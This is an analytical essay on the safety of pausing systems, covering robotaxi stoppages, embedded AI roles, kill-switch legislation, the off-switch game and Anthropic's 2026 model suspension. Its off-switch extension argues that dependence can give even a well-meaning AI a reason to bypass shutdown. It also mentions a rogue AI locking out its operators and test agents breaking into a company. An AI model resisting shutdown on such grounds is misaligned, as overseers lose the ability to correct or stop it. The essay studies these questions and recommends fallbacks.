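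On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to Waymo, they had no notable problems in the first hours, but at about 17:00 requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and resumed it the next day.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes and in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two per vehicle. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. The count also does not distinguish a three-minute stop from an hour-long one, and SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to say how long its disabled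 cars had blocked traffic.

The city's evidence suggests that some of the stops were serious. SFCTA lists 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and robotaxis in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed.

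The nominal safe state was a stationary car with its hazard lights on. The car could stay like that for hours without anyone's attention and not hit anything, but to keep the road open, someone soon had to tell it to go on or move it. The coping time depended on who needed the road. Most drivers could wait a few minutes with some inconvenience, but a delay that long can matter for a patient in an ambulance.

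### How a question that works for one car creates a backlog

Remote assistance is efficient because cars seldom need it at the same time. Suppose that 800 cars each send one request every two hours and that each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. That is about seven requests a minute, so 20 assistants are busy only a third of the time. If the requests are independent, the probability that all 20 assistants are busy at a given moment is below 1 in 10,000.

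Suppose that dark traffic lights make each car send a question after every 30 minutes of driving. At first the fleet sends 27 questions a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until 200 of the 800 cars are stationary, which reduces the number of new questions to 20 a minute. Each stationary car then waits about ten minutes. If the cars send a question after every 15 minutes of driving, 500 are stationary and the wait is 25 minutes.

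These figures are invented, and the average of two long stops per car implies a smaller backlog over the whole day. But they show how a team with plenty of spare capacity can become overloaded when one event raises the demand from every car. This is the same problem as with the generators, except that the cars depend on human attention instead of diesel power. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the time of the blackout, Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across several cities.

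A stopped car can also hold up the next one. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. An assistant who answers questions in order of arrival may clear a car to move when it has nowhere to go, because the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith suggests overloaded assistance as one of several explanations, along with a loss of mobile communications, which other experts also suspected. Waymo later reported a surge in requests, which supports the overload explanation, though the outage also affected mobile networks.

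The effect on emergency services grows with the number of stopped cars. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 junctions, a fire engine's route crosses 20 of them. If one robotaxi has stopped at a random junction, the fire engine has a 2 per cent chance of encountering it. If robotaxis have stopped at 200 random junctions, the fire engine has about a 99 per cent chance of encountering at least one, and it would encounter four on average. The driver can steer around many of them, but detours become less useful because the alternative streets also have stopped cars.

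Removing the cars has the same difficulty. A police officer can move one car in a few minutes, with little effect on the city's other work. When dozens need moving, the officers come from the same limited staff who are directing traffic at dark junctions and responding to the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that they were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. A safety assessment based on a single stopped car, on a day when everything else works, would miss this problem.

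### Smith's floor and its limits

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argued for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). He separates the *attainable* condition, the best that the automated system can achieve in its present state, from the *expected* one, which a working system ought to achieve given the rest of the vehicle and the road. He proposes that, at minimum, the car should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the automated system prevents it.

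If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard makes the road impassable, the car cannot reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. But if a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable outcome, but the car is still expected to reach the shoulder. Smith counts this as a failure by the automated system, though not necessarily one that deserves blame.

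Smith mainly argues that the present definition of a minimal risk condition is circular. If the condition is whatever stop the system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it and therefore qualifies for level 4. This removes the distinction from level 3, where a person may have to provide the safe outcome. After the blackout, Smith applied this argument to Waymo's cars, which are arguably at level 3 if they pause in an active lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not.

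Smith acknowledges that separating the automated system from the rest of the vehicle is difficult, since both may use the same brakes. His floor would still be an improvement because it specifies an outcome a regulator can check. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft United Nations rules, notes that the rules would not require a report when a car reaches its safe condition in an unsafe place, and that they do not define an unsafe place. The comment calls the safe condition a "mitigated risk condition", a change of name that Smith had regretted before it was made.

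The floor would have helped in San Francisco if the waiting cars had been able to pull over. But it applies to each car separately, and a kerb with room for one car may not have room for five. It also doesn't ensure that anyone is available to respond to the cars or collect them. A fleet needs another requirement, such as a limit on how many cars may wait in one area before the operator must clear them.

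### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, calls the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not help so many of them at once. He argues that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also worries that an earthquake could stop thousands of robotaxis when the city needs its roads most.

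Waymo's timeline partly supports his argument. The company began recalling cars at about 15:00, two hours before the surge in requests, because its own facilities had lost power, so it already knew that the outage was affecting its operations. Its representatives told the city that they had wanted passengers to finish their journeys and that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. These are reasonable grounds for not cancelling every trip at once, but they do not explain why the company kept accepting new ones.

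Suspending the service also left the cars on the streets, and they still had to cross more dark junctions to reach a parking place or a depot. Waymo had them pull over and then brought them back in waves. An earlier suspension would have helped mainly because the cars could have started leaving the streets while the assistants still had time to answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This directly addresses the cause of the December backlog. It also removes a human check that the company once thought worthwhile in these conditions, so safety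 depends on how well the cars judge dark junctions alone. The more than 7,000 crossings in one day are useful evidence about that, although assistants had confirmed some of them.

The change would help less after an earthquake, when debris, damaged roads and failed mobile networks could cause the cars to send different requests or prevent them from sending any. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the company can handle that case. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want extra permit requirements for operators above a certain fleet size. The extra requirements for large fleets seem right, since the December problem would not have appeared in a test of ten cars.

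### Wuhan, March 2026

A similar stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

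Unlike San Francisco, Wuhan had no blackout, and police suspected a system failure. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), this failure set off the cars' safety stops. Those stops left the cars in the road, some of them on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that stopping is riskier on a fast road because of the difference in speed between the stopped car and approaching traffic. A stop in an expressway lane can therefore be unsafe even when only one car stops.

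A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for automated driving, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets or expand to new cities. The suspension limited how many cars a future failure could stop, but left the existing ones on the road.

### Coping times compared

A patient who cannot breathe unaided has roughly a litre of usable oxygen in the lungs and blood and uses about a quarter of a litre a minute, so if the ventilator stops, a nurse has a few minutes at most to start pumping air by hand.

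An airliner that loses all its engines at 11 km can glide nearly 190 km, about 17 times as far as it descends. The glide takes 25 minutes at an average of 450 km an hour, though the crew must choose a runway well before then. If the flight controls fail as well, the margin may be only seconds.

A polder is low-lying land that pumps keep dry. If ditches cover 5 per cent of its surface, each millimetre of water that drains into them from the whole area raises their level by 20 mm. If the fields flood when the ditches rise by half a metre, the polder can take 25 mm of water without pumping. A day of heavy rain may bring that much, while groundwater seeping in at 1 mm a day would take 25 days.

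The figures in the table are orders of magnitude, and each applies only to the hazard named.

| System | Hazard | What must continue | Coping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in flight | Crash | Control and thrust | Seconds without control, tens of minutes without thrust |
| Ventilated patient | Lack of oxygen | Pumping of air | Minutes |
| Stopped robotaxi fleet | Delay to emergency vehicles | Remote answers or removal | Minutes |
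| SOHO in emergency mode | Loss of power and heating | Control of its direction | Uncertain, from minutes to many hours with Gyro A stopped |
| Peroxides at Crosby | Fire | Refrigeration | Days |
| Pumped polder | Flooding | Drainage pumps | About a day in heavy rain, weeks in dry weather |

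## When pausing an AI removes a function that keeps a system safe

The systems compared above all need some function, such as refrigeration, steering or a supply of air, to continue after normal operation stops. An AI system may provide that function. Embedded AI is AI that performs a function another system or service relies on. Pausing it means stopping it deliberately and reversibly. Whether a pause is safe depends on what the AI was doing and what else stops with it.

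### Three kinds of stop

People use "shutdown" for three different acts. They may stop the *model*, so the software no longer produces outputs. They may stop the *function*, so nothing does the work the model was doing. Or they may stop the *plant or service* that relied on that work.

At a small research reactor in Indiana, pausing the AI, stopping remote control and shutting down the reactor are separate steps. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how engineers in Idaho adjusted the power of Purdue University's PUR1 reactor by moving an auxiliary control rod over a network. They first used an ordinary digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. If they pause the model, the ordinary loop can keep adjusting the rod. If they also stop the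 loop, nobody adjusts the rod from Idaho, but the reactor keeps running and the staff at Purdue can operate it. The reactor shuts down only when its own control rods go in. PUR1 runs at roughly 10 kW, so its decay heat starts at about 600 watts, and once shut down it is in a passive safe state with respect to overheating.

Public debate often fails to distinguish these acts. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear what a "kill switch" would shut off. The confusion matters because someone trying to shut off one thing can shut off another instead. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. An official who cut power to a whole district to stop a model could therefore turn off the traffic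 lights and leave the model running.

Whether people could stop an advanced AI is a separate question from whether stopping it would do harm. A large literature addresses the first question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews arguments that a malfunctioning agent might be hard to shut down before it causes a catastrophe, and finds that they need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Stopping an AI can do harm even when it obeys the command. If an AI that controls the cooling of nuclear fuel stops when told to, the fuel will start to warm because its decay heat is no longer being removed.

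### What an AI does, and what a pause takes away

An embedded AI can have one of four roles, which differ mainly in how much other equipment stands between its output and the hazard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the best public overview of where such systems are used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and breakers.

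An *adviser* makes predictions or recommendations that people act on. A typical adviser is a predictive maintenance model, which reads sensor data and warns that a machine is wearing out. A hospital program that warns nurses of early sepsis is another. A pause removes the warning but leaves the staff and equipment in place. How long they can do without the warning depends on how early it normally comes. A sepsis warning is of little use a week late. In an invented example from CISA, however, an operator wants 30 days' notice of a generator failure. If that model is paused for a week and a fault appears on the first day, the operator still gets 23 days' notice.

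An *optimiser* chooses settings, such as a target temperature, that a simpler controller maintains. When the optimiser is paused, the controller usually keeps the last setting. This wastes some energy, and the setting may slowly become wrong as the weather or the load changes. CISA's agencies report that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for load balancing, which is close to this role, but they don't name any plants.

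A *direct controller* operates the equipment itself, as the model at PUR1 did. Another recent example comes from fusion research on tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes a framework that combines several learned models to predict and control the plasma. The team tested it on the DIII-D tokamak. If a direct controller stops, something else has to take over unless the process can tolerate a loss of control.

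A *protective function* prevents or limits harm when something goes wrong, or continuously keeps equipment within safe limits. CISA's agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of those small models in controllers, so the role exists in industry, at least on a small scale. It also exists in computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped them. Pausing defensive agents during an attack would remove part of the defence.

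| Role | What a pause removes | What continues | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Warnings and recommendations | Staff and existing controls | Predictive maintenance, in use |
| Optimiser | Adjustment to new conditions | A controller at the last setting | Load balancing, in use |
| Direct controller | Steering | Separate safety systems, if any | PUR1 and DIII-D, as experiments |
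| Protective function | A barrier against harm | Any other barriers | Computer defence, in use; reactor cooling, hypothetical |

Work on AI control of power reactors is at an earlier stage than some headlines suggest. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) simulated a small reactor following electricity demand. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026), from the University of New Mexico, tested neural networks on a computer model of a reactor that its designers call "walk-away safe", which should mean it stays safe without a controller. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes a demonstration project that aims to produce an AI-driven reactor. At PUR1, the reactor's own safety systems could override the AI throughout.

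Gartner (2026), a consultancy, makes a stronger claim about electricity grids, stating that modern networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time. It names no grid, and it sells advice on the subject. Speed governors on turbines and conventional automatic control do most of the second-by-second balancing on large grids, while learned models are more common in forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. A pause in forecasting would leave operators with worse plans for the next day, which would raise costs and use up some reserves, but it would not cause an immediate blackout.

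### The argument from premises

The case that a pause can be dangerous has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The hazard persists after the AI stops.
2. The AI performs the function that keeps the hazard in check.
3. Nothing else takes over that function within the coping time.
4. Pausing the AI is therefore dangerous.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion for a given system has to reject a premise for that system. Each premise is true of some systems and false of others.

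Whether the hazard persists depends on which of the three stops people make. If they stop only the model, the plant keeps running and all its hazards remain. Often they can stop the plant too. A milling machine guided by AI becomes safe within seconds when somebody cuts its power, so the premise fails there. The premise holds for nuclear fuel, an airliner in flight or a patient on a ventilator, where stopping the plant either leaves the hazard in place or causes the harm. The time since shutdown can also matter. An AI that cools a shut-down reactor is much harder to do without in the first hours than a month later.

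In most of the documented deployments, the AI advises, optimises, or steers with a separate safety system behind it, so it does not itself perform the safety function. CISA and its partner agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If operators follow that advice, pausing a language model should not remove a safety function from a power station or a waterworks.

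A model's official role may differ from its role in practice. Suppose a model warns of abnormal pressure, and operators are also supposed to watch the gauge. After two years without a missed warning, they stop looking. The model is still officially advisory, but it has become the only safeguard against an accident, though no one decided that it should be. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may overlook what it misses and may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. They recommend listing the AI components in a plant together with the other components that rely on them. A more direct test is to switch the model off for an afternoon, with staff standing by, and see which problems go unnoticed.

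The premise about takeover compares how long the system stays safe without control with how long a fallback needs to take over. In the earlier spent-fuel pool example, it takes ten days before workers can no longer stand at the pool's edge, so a person with a hose is an adequate fallback for an AI that runs the pumps, provided somebody notices that the pumps have stopped. On an airliner that needs active control to stay level, only an automatic fallback is fast enough. CISA and its partner agencies ask for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Manual control may not work, however, if the last person who ran the plant by hand has retired. There can also be too few people to provide it, as happened in San Francisco when hundreds of robotaxis needed human answers on the same evening.

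All three premises can be true together, and in that case pausing the AI is dangerous. The conclusion that people should leave it running needs a further premise, that running it is less dangerous than pausing it, but people usually pause an AI because they suspect something is wrong with it. A faulty cooling controller may stop cooling even if nobody pauses it. Suppose that an unplanned loss of cooling does ten times as much damage as a planned one, because nobody is ready. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the chance of an unplanned loss exceeds 10 per cent, even if the faulty controller does no other harm.

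Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported AI incidents and found no stop of the AI system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. This suggests that failing to stop is the common mistake. However, such collections include incidents because an AI did harm while running, so the figure cannot show how often a stop would have made things worse.

### Bambauer and Nguyen against kill switches

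In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle it or shut it off. Within weeks, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, attacked the bill in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

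An article posted by the University of Florida begins with a scenario it treats as science fiction: a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States with planes in the air, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers. The article argues that a kill switch will not fix this problem and will create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It recommends that regulators concentrate instead on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

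These two objections need separate answers. It is fair to object that a switch might fail against an AI that has locked its operators out, but that has little bearing on whether stopping the AI would be safe. In the scenario, air traffic control has already failed with the AI running, so stopping the AI would take nothing more away from the pilots.

The objection about infrastructure is the stronger one. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, another opinion piece, argues that as AI agents become embedded in banking, power grids and water systems, a compulsory switch becomes a point of failure in all of them, and an attacker who gains control of it can turn them off. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later.

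An AI service can also stop without anyone switching it off, because a data centre loses its cooling, a supplier goes bankrupt, or an update introduces a bug. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the top objective of shutting itself down, while a sandbox prevents this and the AI does useful work as its second-best option. People might rely on such a system for years before it finds a way to stop. A waterworks that cannot survive a deliberate pause cannot survive these events either, and removing the switch would not reduce its dependence on the AI.

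This answer does not fully resolve the objection. Ordinary failures tend to hit one supplier or one site, but a central switch can stop a model for all its customers in the same minute. That is a common-cause failure, and there may be too few fallbacks to cover every customer at once.

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, in Scientific American, reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that every data-centre chip could require a keep-alive message each minute and stop if none arrives. This applies the de-energisation principle and is fail-safe against a rogue AI, because cutting the link stops the chip. But it is dangerous if a hospital or a grid depends on the chip, since a broken link has the same effect as an order to stop. The isolation valves at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 closed on a loss of power for a similar reason. A keep-alive signal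 would be more defensible if chips doing protective work had a longer time limit or handed over to a fallback before stopping, though a rogue system might then try to pass itself off as protective.

Lieu answers critics of the bill by pointing to June 2026, when the government used an export-control order against two Anthropic models. Lieu complains that officials had no intermediate steps, only inaction or a worldwide outage. On this view, an emergency is a bad time to work out the rules, so graduated steps should be prepared in advance. The common-cause objection also supports preparing them, because throttling a model or stopping it in one region leaves the fallbacks elsewhere free. But a procedure for ordering these steps does not by itself keep equipment such as a pump running.

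Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, address this problem more directly. They argue that dependence on an AI weakens control even when people can technically stop it, because stopping it becomes disruptive, and that fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions reduce the disruption. On this view, an off switch is usable only with the resilience Bambauer and Nguyen call for, and the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest.

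*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency exists anyway, the paper would require people to restore the ability to shut down before the AI may continue any safety-relevant action. The first rule is sensible, but the second can make the system unsafe, because ordering an AI to stop its safety-relevant actions is itself a pause, imposed when nothing can replace the AI. A better rule would let the AI continue only the function that keeps the system safe, under close watch and with no new duties, until a fallback is ready.

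### Dependence and the threat to pause

Regulators may want the power to pause an AI mainly as a threat. If a company knows that an unrepaired fault will lead to a pause, it has a reason to repair the fault, and the pause need never happen. This works only if the company believes the regulator would carry out the threat.

Suppose leaving a fault in place would cause the public 10 units of harm and a pause would cause 2, because few services depend on the model. If the company doesn't fix the fault, the regulator does better by pausing, so its threat to pause is credible. Three years later, hospitals and utilities use the model, and a pause would cause 15 units of harm. The regulator still has the switch and the legal power to use it, but a pause would now do more harm than the fault, so a company that understands this can ignore the threat. If working fallbacks reduce the harm from a pause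 to 3 units, the threat is credible again.

The company therefore has some incentive to make its model hard to do without, or at least no incentive to pay for its customers' fallbacks. Banks that governments consider too big to fail have a similar advantage. Even if customers have no fallbacks, the regulator can respond in two ways. It can threaten a smaller step that does less harm than the fault, such as a limit on new customers. Or it can pause a model once despite the harm, to show other companies that it will carry out its threats, though voters who lose their hospital's computer system may object.

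This argument is about incentives, and so far there are few cases to test it against. The government did act in June 2026, but one of the two models had been public for only three days, so few services can have come to depend on it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would hurt competitiveness and disrupt operations. He was referring to companies stopping their own systems, and regulators may be more willing to order a shutdown. But they would also have to deal with the disruption to operations, which grows as more services depend on the system.

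### What "off" is worth in the off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of shutting down an AI, in which the off state has a value of zero. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can bypass the human and act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow the action, which yields U, or press the off switch, which yields 0.

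A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the off switch when it is negative. Deferring then gives the robot the benefit of the good actions without the harm of the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They conclude that uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

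Let the action be worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

on average. Deferring yields

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

so the robot gains 0.5 by leaving the decision to the human.

The following extension is not in the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the robot also keeps a cooling system running, so that being off costs 20. The human judges only whether the proposed action is good or bad and forgets the cooling. Deferring now yields

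0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

which is worse than the 0.4 from acting at once. In the bad case the human avoids a loss of 5 by causing a loss of 20. If a fallback takes over the cooling and reduces the cost of being off to 1, deferring yields

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

and it is again the best choice. The two options break even when being off costs 5, which is the harm that the switch prevents.

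| Cost of being off | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who ignores the cost | Deferring to a human who counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 (with a fallback) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 (without one) | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.4 |

The last column shows that the theorem still holds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of off to 0 "without loss of generality", which is mathematically correct because only differences in value affect the choice. Adding 20 to every outcome makes off worth 0 and the action worth 21 or 15. A rational human then never presses the switch, and deferring does as well as acting. But a human who mistakenly takes the zero to mean that nothing happens when the machine goes off is irrational in the game's sense, and the theorem does not cover irrational humans.

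A robot that cared only about the welfare of a human who forgets the cooling would bypass the off switch. Dependence can therefore give even a well-meaning machine a reason to resist a pause, and a fallback removes that reason. The machine may also overestimate its own importance. If it puts the harm from being off at 20 when the true figure is 1, it will resist for no good reason. People would be wise to take the figure from tests of the fallback and not from the AI.

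Pressing the switch by mistake also becomes more harmful. Suppose the human accounts for the full loss from switching the machine off but presses the switch by mistake once in 50 times. If being off causes a loss of 20, deferring yields 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.008, so the mistakes cancel the machine's whole benefit. With the fallback, deferring yields 0.76. Perez describes the same trade-off for an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press. The button has to be easy to reach in an emergency, but a needless stop can injure riders.

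Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider one kind of irrational human. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and conclude that showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They attribute this to the toddler's judgement. But the example is persuasive partly because the switch would leave a small child alone in a car stopped in traffic. If the switch summoned an adult, letting the child press it would do much less harm.

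Later papers have mostly varied the human's rationality and the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game to handle other kinds of irrational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about human preferences. Uncertainty does not solve the cooling problem, though. The robot in the extension is as uncertain as before about its action, but it opposes being switched off because it knows what happens when it is off.

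### Doing nothing as a baseline

A related assumption appears in research on side effects. A robot that someone tells to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Instead of listing everything it must not break, designers can subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = r − β d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the robot has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart s and s′ are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines which baseline to use.

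The starting state is an obvious baseline, but it doesn't account for changes that would happen without the robot. In one of the team's simulated grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With two of the three distance measures the team tried, a robot penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. The *inaction baseline* is instead the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing. The team defines doing nothing as having the same effect as being turned off, so this baseline is a world in which the AI is paused.

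This works for the sushi but fails when the belt is about to drop a vase and the robot earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. The vase would break if the robot did nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a lasting change. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each step with what would have happened if the robot had been idle for that step only, then following both paths forward to catch delayed effects.

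They point out that even this baseline fails when inaction is disastrous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Their preferred measure of distance counts the states that have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Hardly any states can be reached after a crash, so almost nothing the AI does while driving can make states harder to reach than that, and it can spill coffee all over the car without penalty.

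When an AI maintains an active safe state, doing nothing leads to harm. This causes problems for a penalty that measures the AI's impact against a baseline in which it is paused. If the AI cools a reactor, the baseline is a melted core. The AI could empty the site's emergency water tank to spare a pump, and the penalty would register no harm because a meltdown is worse. If the penalty also counts changes for the better, it penalizes the AI for keeping the core intact. In both cases, the designers have treated the paused state as neutral when it is the worst state available.

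Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether such penalties make a robot disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the robot disabled the switch when their measure penalised only losses, but not when it penalised change in either direction. However, penalising change in either direction also discourages useful changes.

They suggest a better definition of inaction, such as following the road, and concede that this is hard to define for every task. Defining it is easier for the operator of a single plant, who can use whatever the fallback would do as the baseline. For example, the standby controller might hold the last safe setting, or the night shift might run the pumps by hand. Compared with that baseline, emptying the emergency tank counts as damage. The comparison is misleading if the fallback would fail, so someone has to know that the standby controller works.

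## What takes over when the AI stops

A fallback is the person, program or procedure that takes over a function when the usual one stops. An embedded AI can have four main kinds of fallback. An earlier or weaker model can do the same work less well, a simple automatic controller can hold the equipment steady, or trained people can run it by hand. The operator can also keep the AI running until the plant reaches a passive safe state, then withdraw it.

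A usable fallback has to take over within the coping time. It should not share the fault that prompted the pause, and it needs enough capacity for every user of the AI to switch to it in the same hour. Like any standby function, it needs regular use or testing.

| Fallback | Speed | Independence from the AI's fault | Capacity when everyone switches | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or weaker model | Seconds if the switch is automatic, otherwise hours or days | Often poor within one developer | Depends on the developer's computers | Good until the developer retires the model |
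| Simple controller | Seconds or less | Good, apart from shared sensors | Good, since each plant has its own | Only if operators run it regularly |
| Trained people | Minutes to hours | Good, if they can see the plant without the AI | Poor | Fades with disuse |
| Running the plant down first | Minutes to years | None until the end, then complete | Good for the plants, but the public loses the service | Good where plants stop for maintenance |

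### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest real test of a fallback model so far took place in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive computer security. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

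The order arrived at 17:21 Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a log of service notices, records the suspension notice at 20:50 the same evening. Anthropic had about three and a half hours to prepare, and its customers had no advance notice.

When Fable 5 was suspended, what replaced it depended on how a customer used it. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model from late May. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a summary of the company's instructions. Other companies' software reaches the models through an interface called the API. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), an issue of the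 newsletter This week in Claude, reports that API requests for Fable 5 returned errors. Developers had to switch their programs to another model themselves.

Amazon's cloud service AWS, which resells the models, revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers they could keep using Opus 4.8 but left them to make the switch. A little over two hours after Anthropic's notice, Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that it would run customers' Custom Agents on Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 was unavailable in the personal agent, as Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to many models, automatically skipped Fable 5 when it chose the model. Owners of applications that requested Fable 5 by name had to rewrite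 them.

The fallback model was the same in each case, so the difference in speed came from what the customers had prepared. Two hours is quick for a writing assistant but far too slow for a system with a coping time of minutes.

Reports disagree about when access returned. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, puts it at about 18 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, implies an outage a few days shorter than the true figure, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* gives 18 days. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) settle this, dating the suspension to 12 June and the restoration to 1 July. The 18-day figure covers only the export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June, while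 customers of the cloud services waited somewhat longer for Fable 5. Notion closed its incident after 18 days and 19 hours.

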